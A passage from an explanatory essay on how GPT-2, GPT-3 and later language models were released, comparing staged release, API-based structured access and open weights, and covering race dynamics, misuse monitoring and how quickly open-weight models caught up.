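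Leahy's copy turned out to be poor, which makes it unusually easy to separate this argument from the worry about misuse. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 109.47 where GPT-2 scored 8.63, and lower is better. Leahy thought it was probably worse at writing than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. In the *Addendum*, Leahy suggested that it might still save someone some computing in building a better model, but gave another reason for keeping it back: releasing it would undermine the message. One reader on the discussion forum LessWrong called the gesture "purely symbolic". Symbolism was more or less the point, but withholding a weak model is a small sacrifice and does not show whether people would withhold a valuable one.

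This argument justifies a pause before release, with some discussion during it, but not a refusal to build the model, since there would then be nothing to practise on. The pause need not be long, so someone who wants AI to advance quickly can still support it.

The most direct reply, which EleutherAI also made, is that hiding a model delays the defences against it. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," Rowan Zellers, lead author of the paper on Grover, a Seattle team's model designed to write fake news, told Shevlane. Zellers still kept the largest Grover model from the public for some months, partly because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way", but gave it to researchers who asked by email. OpenAI's example had influenced Zellers despite their disagreement, but not everyone followed it. In September 2019 the software company Salesforce released a model slightly larger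 than GPT-2, arguing that voluntary moratoriums by scientists were not enough to control misuse.

Practising on harmless models also has a drawback, because false alarms may teach people to ignore real ones. Many language researchers thought GPT-2 was nothing special, and Howard reported at the time that they saw no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Zelikman openly wanted attention, arguing that lawmakers would not act without it. AI usually improves in small steps, so it is hard to say which step calls for caution. One researcher noted that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 and sarcastically concluded that it was now dangerous.

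People can also apply a precedent beyond its original purpose. *GPT2, Five Years On* warns that rules made in the name of AI safety create power structures, which people should treat as dangerous in themselves. On this view, people can invoke "safety" to justify oversight before anyone has measured the risk.

For years the precedent seemed to have failed. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), the industry dropped staged release and settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. But in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to eleven partners and about 40 other organisations, for defensive security work. The model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system. Anthropic's founders include Clark, who had managed the public side of GPT-2's release.

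Holding back GPT-2 may not have helped prepare for this decision. Anthropic had far better evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019, and might have done the same without that precedent. Still, the fear that false alarms would lead people to dismiss later warnings does look overstated. The developer Simon Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected that the caution was warranted this time.

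### Starting a race

Pesenti and Leahy asked developers to take more care in building better AI, but neither request depended on the view that better AI should come later. The argument about acceleration does depend on that view, because its premise is that speed itself is dangerous.

Releasing an impressive model can give people less time to make later models safe, even if the first model never harms anyone. The release shows investors and rivals what is possible, so money comes in and the rivals hurry to launch their own models. Each rival then has a reason to cut testing short, because customers may go elsewhere while it waits. As a result, the next generation of models arrives sooner.

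Anthropic was founded by former OpenAI employees, including people who had led the training of GPT-3, and had these concerns from the start. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that rapid progress may set off "competitive races" in which companies or countries deploy untrustworthy systems. The company said it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries rather than years. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating its best models' abilities.

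Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun offering Claude to the public, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

That gap had narrowed largely because of OpenAI. On 30 November 2022 it launched ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. In early February Google announced its chatbot Bard, and the next day Microsoft presented one for its search engine Bing. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic opened Claude to customers. The essay *Should GPT exist?*, from the same period, describes how people kept getting in touch to say that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were risking humanity's future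 by rushing.

These events roughly match the argument's prediction, but their order does not prove that ChatGPT caused all of them. Microsoft had been funding OpenAI since 2019, and Google already had its own large language models. ChatGPT may have sped up the launch of their chatbots more than it sped up the research behind them.

The events also suggest that restricting access to a model's weights is a poor way to prevent a race. ChatGPT, a free product that anyone could try, set off a rush of chatbots even though OpenAI did not release its weights. Developers had been using GPT-3 through the API for more than two years without setting off a comparable rush. Someone whose main fear is a race should worry about a popular closed product at least as much as about researchers downloading weights.

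The risk of acceleration would therefore justify stronger measures than OpenAI took with GPT-3. A company would have to avoid impressive launches and perhaps keep quiet about its results, since rivals can also learn what to build from a paper. If training the model itself contributes to the race, the company should not build it at all. Anthropic did not go that far. It argued that some safety problems appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them, so researchers who refused to build such models would fall behind on the most important work.

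The usual objection to holding a model back is that another company will launch one anyway. Claude's history partly supports this. Anthropic held Claude back, but OpenAI still launched ChatGPT, so the delay was at most the time between Claude's training and ChatGPT's launch, about six to nine months. That is still a meaningful delay, and it might have been longer if several companies had held back. Whether it is good on balance depends on how people use the time.

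Holding back is also expensive for a company that needs money to train its next model. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Anthropic's statement, one reader asked what public deployment would achieve apart from making the race worse. Another pointed out that Claude's limited release came about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested. The timing shows how hard it would be for one company to keep waiting while its competitors found customers, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic released Claude to raise money.

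A joint slowdown would spread that burden, but companies would have to agree to it. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reported that Anthropic's company account had endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on the speed of AI development. The post found no sign of support for the letter from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk or Mark Zuckerberg.

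### Can anyone decide not to?

People can answer any argument for restraint by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. Anastasia Chan, a philosopher at Macquarie University, thought both sides gave in to this thinking too easily. Chan called it technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then reshapes society whatever people want.

Chan argued that both fearful and hopeful accounts of GPT-3 paid too little attention to the people who decide whether to train, launch or regulate a model. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti expected GPT-3 to help fill the world with "semantic garbage" and advised people to become more intelligent and critical readers. Chan objected that they were planning for life after the damage when governments and developers could still prevent it. The AI ethicist Kevin LaGrandeur, who was more hopeful, wanted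 outside regulation only as a last resort because it could slow useful progress. Chan thought he trusted companies to protect the public even when doing so would cost them money.

Chan took some warnings seriously. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse had found that GPT-3 could produce extremist manifestos after seeing only a few tweets, paragraphs or forum threads, whereas GPT-2 had needed hours of extra training. They called for public policy, education and new social norms before such text became common, and Chan thought such pessimism was useful because it left people something to do. Chan's proposals included audits before a model's release, reports on its effects afterwards, and company ethics teams with the power to change or stop a project. These measures could apply to an API as well as to downloadable weights.

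This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the spread of a model is inevitable. It is less effective against the fear of a race, which does not assume that technology spreads regardless of what people choose. Companies that are free to wait can still hurry because each expects the others to. Zelikman recognized this problem in 2019. The governments and large corporations that would gain the most from a machine for faking public opinion were also the ones that could afford to build it, so Zelikman wanted laws and international agreements as well as restraint by OpenAI.

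## The case for controlled access

According to Axios, Sam Altman shared Jerome Pesenti's concern about GPT-3's toxic output, but he defended the closed beta and pointed out that a new toxicity filter now ran by default. Pesenti wanted developers to make the technology safe before they built products on it, while Altman thought a company had to watch people use a model to find out what was wrong with it. At a 2021 panel discussion that Shevlane quotes, Altman said more generally that he wanted to deploy systems step by step and keep "the ability to pull it back". He did not think it would work to build a very powerful AI "in a vacuum" and launch it once its developers were sure of it, as some people believed.

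Supporters of controlled access agree with critics of restriction that outsiders have to use an early model before anyone can understand it. They also agree with defenders of restriction that nobody should release something dangerous that they can't take back. An API seems to satisfy both demands. Shevlane named the general approach in *Structured access* (2022). The developer lets people use the model without giving them a copy. The developer has to limit what they do with it and stop them from getting around those limits by altering the model or working out how to rebuild it.

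### How structured access works

With an API, a developer can let people run a model without giving them a file they can copy. Trying to make the file itself safe works badly. For example, Microsoft published most of DialoGPT, a chatbot inspired by GPT-2, but left out the code for getting replies from it because the replies might be offensive. As Shevlane points out, users then had either a chatbot that couldn't reply or, if they found the missing code elsewhere, a fully working one.

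OpenAI's control over GPT-3 began with requiring approval for developers' apps. OpenAI was especially wary of open-ended apps, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. An app that only passed prompts to GPT-3 would have given the public access to the model without the other safeguards. A developer could reduce the risk by having a person check the text, keeping the app to one topic, capping the length of replies or making users log in. OpenAI also banned some uses altogether, such as targeted advertising and apps that dealt with people in sensitive settings like psychiatry or credit checks.

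Once an app was running, a quota limited how much text it could request. Solaiman describes a common form of rate limiting in which each request draws on an allowance that refills over time, and a user who has used it up must wait. This hardly affects someone trying out an idea, but it seriously hinders a spammer who needs a million messages. Quotas also make it harder for a rival to copy GPT-3 by training a new model on its output. That output is more useful for training if it includes the odds GPT-3 gave to every possible next word. According to Shevlane, the API by default showed the odds for only the five most likely words, presumably for this reason.

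Filters check the text itself. OpenAI offered developers a tool that rated how toxic a reply was. An employee told Shevlane that the company assumed developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and would use whatever safe tool it gave them. But someone has to decide what the filter blocks, and Solaiman warns that blocking sensitive topics can shut out whole groups of people. For example, a filter that stopped GPT-3 from writing about Muslims would have removed the violent sentences Abubakar Abid found, but also everything else about Muslims.

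OpenAI also monitored apps after approving them. Staff asked developers for test accounts and tried the apps. GPT-3 was producing billions of words a day, far too many for people to read, so software did most of the checking. One program looked for political text in case somebody was using GPT-3 to write election propaganda.

When OpenAI found abuse, it could cut off access or ask for changes. In April 2021 it emerged that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players complained about their privacy and about false alarms over phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company had anticipated problems with political content but was "somewhat surprised" by this. OpenAI could still act on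 the unforeseen problem because it controlled access to the model. If the game's makers had held a copy of the weights, OpenAI could have asked for a filter but could not have enforced the request by cutting off access.

OpenAI's last step was to widen access as it learned. In 2020 it said it expected to allow more kinds of use over time and to draw finer distinctions among the uses that worried it. By March 2021 the API had tens of thousands of developers. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist that November, it cited safeguards including a question-answering service meant to be more truthful.

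The API gave OpenAI much finer control over GPT-3 than it had over GPT-2. Staged release had let it choose only which size of GPT-2 to publish and when, and a smaller model is worse at both harmless and harmful tasks. With the API, OpenAI could allow one use of GPT-3 and refuse another, so it could consider risks it had not raised with GPT-2, such as medical diagnosis or sorting tweets by political sentiment. But it was very difficult to write legal terms that made these finer distinctions. For example, an employee told Shevlane that OpenAI was happy for a researcher to show GPT-3 to friends, but did not want anyone questioning it about Muhammad on stage in London.

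An API can also reach people who would struggle to run a model themselves. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that running a model like GPT-3 took hardware costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even when EleutherAI released a model about a hundredth of the size, people constantly complained that they couldn't use it. Leahy agreed that an API was in some ways more open than a download.

### What reversibility is worth

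In 1980 David Collingridge argued that people usually learn how a new technology affects society only after it has become too widespread to withdraw. Shevlane argues that an API eases both parts of this problem, because the developer finds out sooner how people are using the model and can still stop them.

The value of being able to stop depends on how likely the model is to do harm. In an illustration whose numbers are not estimates for GPT-3, a model's life has two equal periods. Full release brings 1 unit of benefit in each period. The model has a probability *p* of being harmful, in which case it also does 10 units of harm per period.

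If the developer publishes the weights at the start, it cannot act on anything it learns later. Over two periods the expected value is

2 − 20*p*.

Suppose instead that the developer limits access in the first period, so that it brings half the benefit and half the harm. That period is worth 0.5 − 5*p*. Suppose also that this limited use always reveals whether the model is harmful. If it is, the developer withdraws it, and the second period is worth nothing. If it isn't, which has probability 1 − *p*, the developer opens access fully and gains 1. The total is

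0.5 − 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.5 − 6*p*.

Limited release is better when 1.5 − 6*p* > 2 − 20*p*, or when *p* is above 1/28 (about 3.6%). So a developer who was 95% sure that a model was harmless should still limit it at first.

The threshold depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If the harm is only twice the benefit, *p* has to exceed 25% before limiting access is better. Someone who thinks GPT-3 could do little harm beyond producing bad blog posts can accept the calculation and still want the weights published.

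A third option is to let everyone use the API from the first day and withdraw it if it proves harmful. That is worth 1 − 10*p* in the first period and 1 − *p* in the second, or 2 − 11*p* in total.

| Chance that the model is harmful | Weights published at once | Limited API, then open | Open API from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.80 | 1.44 | 1.89 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
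| 25% | −3.00 | 0.00 | −0.75 |

An open API does better than a limited one whenever *p* is below 10%. On these numbers, someone who thought GPT-3 was probably harmless could support OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights and still object to the seventeen months in which people needed approval to use the API. The example assumes that API access is as useful as having the weights, which is untrue for researchers who need to look inside the model.

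The weakest assumption is that the developer will discover the harm during limited use. If it discovers nothing, it opens access in the second period regardless, and limited release is worth 1.5 − 15*p*. This is three quarters of the value of publishing the weights, 2 − 20*p*, so limiting access is never the best choice. When *p* is below 10%, publishing the weights is worth more. When *p* is above 10%, both options do more harm than good, and the developer should release nothing. The advantage of limited release therefore depends entirely on what the developer learns from it. If the developer has an even chance of discovering the harm, the threshold for limiting access rises from 3.6% to about 5.3%.

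OpenAI did miss some misuse. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He had no access to the API, so a PhD student ran the prompts for him. For two weeks Porr published about one self-help post a day, with very little editing, and one reached the top of Hacker News, a popular online forum. The experiment ended because Porr decided to stop, not because OpenAI noticed. Porr told Shevlane that nothing in the text of such a post shows that it is a misuse. He deceived readers by posting the text on a blog without saying that GPT-3 had written it, and OpenAI could not see the blog through the API.

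Other harms might appear only after years or when very many people use a model, and a small trial would miss those too. The developer must also be willing to act on what it finds. Shevlane notes that banning a use OpenAI had previously allowed would disrupt the customers who relied on it, which gives the company a reason not to ban it.

### What OpenAI learned from its users

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the best evidence that developers learn from people using their models. GPT-3 itself was trained only to continue text. It might answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

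Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they changed this. They began mainly with prompts that customers had typed into the API, and added some that hired contractors wrote. The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs to compare, and a ranking of nine gives 36. A separate "reward model" learned from these pairs to give each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the reward model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Training adjusted the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as likely as possible.
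3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, all from the API, and the reward model scored the answers. Further training made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first stage.

The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining.

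This result is important for the argument about stepping stones. People preferred the answers from a model less than a hundredth of the size, because OpenAI had studied what they asked for. The judges were about 40 contractors, though, and more than 96% of the training data was in English, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the world would prefer.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement depended on the API. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of tasks built from public datasets, and the contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT. The comparison gave InstructGPT an advantage because the test prompts, like most of its training prompts, came from the API, although from different customers. But that advantage also supports the case for learning from use, since the academic collections were a poor guide to what customers wanted, and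 OpenAI knew what they wanted because it received their prompts. If people had downloaded GPT-3, they would have entered similar prompts on thousands of separate machines, and nobody would have had the full collection.

OpenAI therefore learned these lessons first. It put an early InstructGPT on the API in January 2021 and explained the method a year later. Researchers had already published the basic technique, which they had used to train models to summarise text, but outsiders had to wait for evidence that it worked so well on everyday requests. Solaiman mentions an open-source attempt to reproduce InstructGPT by CarperAI, a lab within EleutherAI, which announced its plans in October 2022. By then OpenAI had been offering such models for 21 months. Its customers benefited from a better model during that time, but they had supplied much of the material that OpenAI's staff learned from.

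### Safety and sales

A sceptic could argue that OpenAI would have done all this even if it cared nothing for safety, because a company cannot easily sell a model that everyone can download. An employee told Shevlane that OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that having a product was good for its relationship with Microsoft. Microsoft soon had an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Voicebot's *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) reports that Microsoft built GPT-3 into Power Apps, a programming tool for businesses, and used a descendant of the model in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in late 2020 to start their own organisation. They did not publicly criticise OpenAI, but many onlookers assumed that commercial pressure had driven them out, and gave the API as the obvious example.

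OpenAI openly listed making money first among its reasons for choosing an API, but it also turned away business. Bakz Awan, who makes YouTube videos about GPT-3, told Voicebot that OpenAI had "intentionally stunted growth by withholding it" and deserved praise for accepting less money. The waitlist is only modest evidence of good intentions, since a new service may also make people wait because it isn't ready to serve them all. The bans on political and adult uses are better evidence, although they also protected the company's reputation.

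Cutting off a spammer protects people whatever the company's motive. Shevlane points out that selling access and preventing misuse both require control over who uses the model, and he allows that the protection may have been a side benefit of a business plan. The motive matters when the two aims conflict, as when a paying customer's product turns out to be harmful, or when researchers want access that brings in no revenue. OpenAI did make the company behind AI Dungeon change the game, even though this annoyed players. This one case is encouraging, but critics are right that outsiders had to trust OpenAI's own account of most of its decisions.

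### Who gets to decide

Structured access also gives one company a great deal of power. Solaiman argues that large developers already influence how AI systems behave and the field's direction, and that their products can impose the values of a few Western countries on users everywhere. As of March 2022, OpenAI did not offer the API in China or Russia, so researchers there had no approved way to study GPT-3.

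OpenAI's founders once shared this worry. In a 2015 interview that Shevlane quotes, Altman and Elon Musk said they wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone". When the interviewer asked whether that would help Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs could restrain the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else was the greater danger. OpenAI, by then run by Altman, kept control of GPT-3 and decided who could use it and for what.

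Shevlane accepts that the API gives the developer power, but thinks it gives governments more power too. The European Union's draft AI law, for example, would have banned systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or mentally disabled people. If thousands of apps run on one company's API, a regulator can check whether that company refuses such uses, rather than searching the whole market as it would have to if everyone had the weights. On this view, an API under public oversight could be more democratic than open release, which lets more people use AI but gives the public no say in how others use it.

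This is a good argument about what could happen, but in GPT-3's first years OpenAI wrote the rules, enforced them and heard the complaints. An employee conceded to Shevlane that small companies shouldn't be making such decisions, but said OpenAI had to without decent regulation. The argument also depends on a government that people would trust with this control, which Shevlane acknowledges by limiting the argument to democratic countries.

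### When other people have the model

None of these controls helps if a spammer can download an equivalent model elsewhere. That became possible with GPT-2, and one OpenAI employee expected the same with GPT-3, telling Shevlane that its head start was "a year, at best". The head start lasted about two years, partly because of luck. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, had agreed to supply EleutherAI with the hardware to train a full-size copy, but in April 2021 Leahy was still waiting for hundreds of Nvidia chips, which were delayed by a global shortage.

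Controlled access could work even if other companies had models like GPT-3, as long as they controlled theirs too. Cohere in Canada and AI21 Labs in Israel both trained such models and sold access through APIs under rules very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane noticed that the company name in AI21's terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter. In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models*, which recommended rate limits, content filters, approval of applications and monitoring. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supported it.

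But agreement among the companies that sell access does not bind anyone else. A month later BigScience released BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3, for anyone to download. BLOOM's licence forbids certain uses, but Solaiman notes that such terms are hard to enforce because nobody can fully monitor what people do with a downloaded model. The cost of hardware probably still deterred most casual spammers, who would have found a commercial API cheaper and easier.

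Structured access did even less to constrain other large developers. They had their own computers and OpenAI's published paper, and Shevlane concedes that OpenAI had no control over what they did with its ideas.

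## Did restriction slow the building of stronger models?

By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, the London AI laboratory DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, without GPT-3's weights. People outside the big companies had to wait until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, when Meta offered researchers the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3.

Both intervals come from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of how such models spread from one developer to others. Cottier concluded that withholding weights kept many people from having a model like GPT-3, but he doubted that releasing the weights would have given much help to the companies building stronger models.

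### Nine case studies

Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022. He looked at nine language models, including GPT-3, and recorded when each was trained, what it cost, how many people worked on it and what its developer published. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it had a similar design and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven qualified. He included two weaker models for other reasons, one of which was EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B.

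Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the project, working mainly from public sources, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He estimated what would have happened if developers had published more or less, giving a best guess and a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The intervals are one person's judgement, since nobody could run the experiment. Cottier warned that many of his figures were highly uncertain, that he was generalising from a few cases in one narrow field, and that many of his conclusions relied more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

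He also thought it would be good to delay very powerful AI by limiting the spread of the means to build it. Someone with that aim might have liked to find that withholding weights slowed the leading companies. He didn't find that, which counts slightly in favour of his study.

The dates are more reliable than the guesses, though they also involve some judgement. Cottier treated OPT-175B as equal to GPT-3 because its accuracy was only about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. That was just within his limit, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary. With a slightly stricter limit, the wait for an equal model would have been longer than 23 months.

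Nine other GPT-3-like models existed before OPT-175B appeared. HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, was the first to become public, a year after the GPT-3 paper. The others included Gopher, Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs, and Google's PaLM. Microsoft, which helped build one of the nine, had access to GPT-3's weights through its licence, but the other developers did not.

This is good evidence that a company can build a stronger model without the weights of an earlier one. Developers normally train a larger model from random starting weights, so the old weights don't save them the main expense. They need to know what design to use and have the computers, text and engineers to train it.

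### Computers and engineers

Computers were the hardest of these needs to meet. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and Meta's copy show how much money this took and how quickly the price fell.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including tests and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
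| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from Meta's use of better chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Meta also benefited from two years of published methods and free software.

Cottier estimated that computing cost 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project of this kind, with an interval of 3 to 81. Collecting the text cost even less than salaries. But finding people who could keep hundreds of chips working together for weeks and work out why a training run had failed was harder than the salary costs suggest. Skill and money could partly replace each other. Cottier thought that a group with about $2 million for computing would have needed staff and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes and managed with about four people who had two years of relevant experience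 between them.

EleutherAI had volunteers but not enough chips. Sid Black, a lead developer of GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier there was a 40–50% chance that the team had the skill to build a full-size copy of GPT-3 and lacked only the computing power. Cottier thought this was too optimistic, because the team had never got far enough to encounter the problems of training at that size. He still thought the team would have had a more than 20% chance of succeeding by February 2022 with enough computing power from the start.

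### What more openness would have saved

Cottier then estimated how much time or money particular kinds of openness saved, or would have saved. The table also includes his estimate of the effect of simply knowing about GPT-3.

| What developers had, or could have had | Who would benefit | Best guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code | EleutherAI, building GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months sooner | 1–6 months |
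| GPT-3's training code | Meta, building OPT-175B | 2 weeks sooner | 1–6 weeks |
| A large enough set of training text, with code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks sooner | 1–10 weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings, which OpenAI did publish | Anyone copying GPT-3 | 8% less computing | 1–20% |
| The weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | People adapting models to applied tasks | Half a month sooner | 0–2 months |
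| Knowledge of GPT-3 and its success | DeepMind and Google | 6 months sooner | 1–18 months |

Code would have helped EleutherAI more than Meta because Meta had more engineers, and they were more experienced. Google and OpenAI already had their own private code. Cottier was 90% confident that code published a year or more after a model would speed up the leading companies' later releases by no more than a month.

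The 8% figure shows how rough these estimates are. Before training a large model, developers choose settings such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, usually by experimenting on smaller models. One experienced researcher told Cottier that these experiments took perhaps 10% of a project's computing. Cottier's own first guess was 35%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16%, then halved that to 8% because settings published for other models would have partly substituted for GPT-3's. EleutherAI did copy GPT-3's settings. In his summary, Cottier says this saved the group a month, but elsewhere in the study he says two weeks.

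The estimate for weights is the most relevant to GPT-3, because OpenAI withheld the weights. Cottier expected that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would at least double the amount of research on such models. Researchers could try out prompts without limits and retrain the models as they liked, so they would get better results on applied tasks a little sooner. But he thought that researchers could already do most of this work through an API, and that little of it would help with the engineering needed to train a larger model. He expected no significant effect on the more basic abilities that come from using more computing power and text.

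That estimate may not apply to an earlier release. OPT-175B and BLOOM arrived two years after GPT-3, when the leading companies had moved on to better models. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights in June 2020, researchers everywhere would have had the best language model in the world. Cottier thought the need for computing power and skilled staff would still have delayed the next model, which is plausible, but he had no such early release to study.

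The half-month estimate may also be too low if progress means more useful models as well as larger ones. InstructGPT took little extra computing, so outsiders with GPT-3's weights could have tried similar methods in 2020. But they would have lacked the customer prompts that OpenAI learned from, so it is hard to say whether they would have succeeded before OpenAI did.

### What the paper gave away

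Cottier thought Google and DeepMind already had the computers, engineers and text to build something like GPT-3 but were not convinced it would be worth the money. The GPT-3 paper showed that it was, which is why his estimate for knowledge of GPT-3 is so much larger than his estimates for code or weights.

The people Cottier asked did not fully agree about this. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, said that DeepMind had already begun to build larger language models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". A second researcher thought GPT-3 had moved other laboratories in this direction about a year early. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, found GPT-3 "impressive from an engineering point of view" but not surprising. Cottier estimated that GPT-3 had arrived 11 months ahead of schedule, based on the second researcher's comment and several ways of reading the growth in computing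 used for language models. He lowered the estimate to six months for the effect on Google and DeepMind, partly because of Turc's answer and because both companies had been growing more interested in such models since 2018.

If the main idea was in the paper, a company that wanted to slow its rivals should have delayed publishing it. Cottier believed that OpenAI did, and estimated that it could have published four months earlier. He estimated that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both developers seem to have been motivated partly by caution. Cottier thought both delays probably slowed the spread of these models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

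His other figures allow a rough estimate. If DeepMind and Google would have taken six months longer to reach the same point without the paper, OpenAI's four-month delay in publishing it set them back about four months. Waiting another six months would have set them back ten months in total. Any longer delay would have had no further effect, because they would have found the idea themselves. The interval around the six-month figure is 1 to 18 months, so these estimates could easily be wrong by a lot, but even a short delay to the paper may have mattered more to the leading companies than two years without the weights.

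OpenAI undid some of this caution by opening the private beta, which made GPT-3 famous. The API kept GPT-3's weights from competitors but also showed them what they could gain by building their own models. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most helped others build similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. He couldn't tell whether Google and DeepMind had responded to the publicity, the paper or inside knowledge.

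Other companies' openness made OpenAI's secrecy less effective too. Nvidia sells chips to developers of large models, so it has a commercial reason to help them. In 2019 it published Megatron-LM, its code for training such models, but not the model it had built with that code. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used the code. Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade", in which tools, datasets and smaller models spread first and make it easier to rebuild a model whose owner has published neither weights nor code.

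The critics' argument that withholding GPT-3's weights slowed capability research is therefore weak. Outsiders contributed to stronger models, but mostly through work they could do without GPT-3. Defenders who wanted restriction to slow AI have no more reason to be satisfied, because OpenAI published the idea behind the model even though it withheld the weights.

### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

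At the end of 2022, Cottier thought it 70% likely that the three leading developers at the time, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed each year. He also expected other developers to keep reacting with openness for at least five years. He thought researchers without access to the best models would keep complaining, and at least one developer able to match the leaders within a year would give them access.

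The leading companies have mostly become more closed. When the research group Epoch AI listed the main models in May 2026, outsiders could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 only through the companies' own services. Epoch AI had no figure for the computing used to train any of them, whereas OpenAI had published GPT-3's. But OpenAI and Google now release the weights of some weaker models while keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it launched the more capable GPT-5, and Google has released the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Cottier's forecast of a steady move towards secrecy did not capture this pattern.

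Four years into the five-year period, other developers are still releasing weights, though not the ones Cottier expected. He named Meta as a likely source, and Meta did supply the leading open-weight models for some time, but by April 2026 it was offering its new model, Muse Spark, only through an API. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observed that the open models people discussed, once almost always Meta's, now all came from China. Even there, Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models behind an API. The continued releases confirm Cottier's prediction but not necessarily his explanation, since a company may publish weights for reasons unrelated to frustrated researchers.

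The meaning of "open" has also changed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a good description of its training. Many developers now publish the weights and say less about how they trained the model.

Open-weight models are much closer to the leading models than they were in GPT-3's time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had first reached 93 days before that date. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

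Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first five months of 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It counts an open model as having caught up once test scores no longer clearly favour the older closed model, which is generous to open models. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

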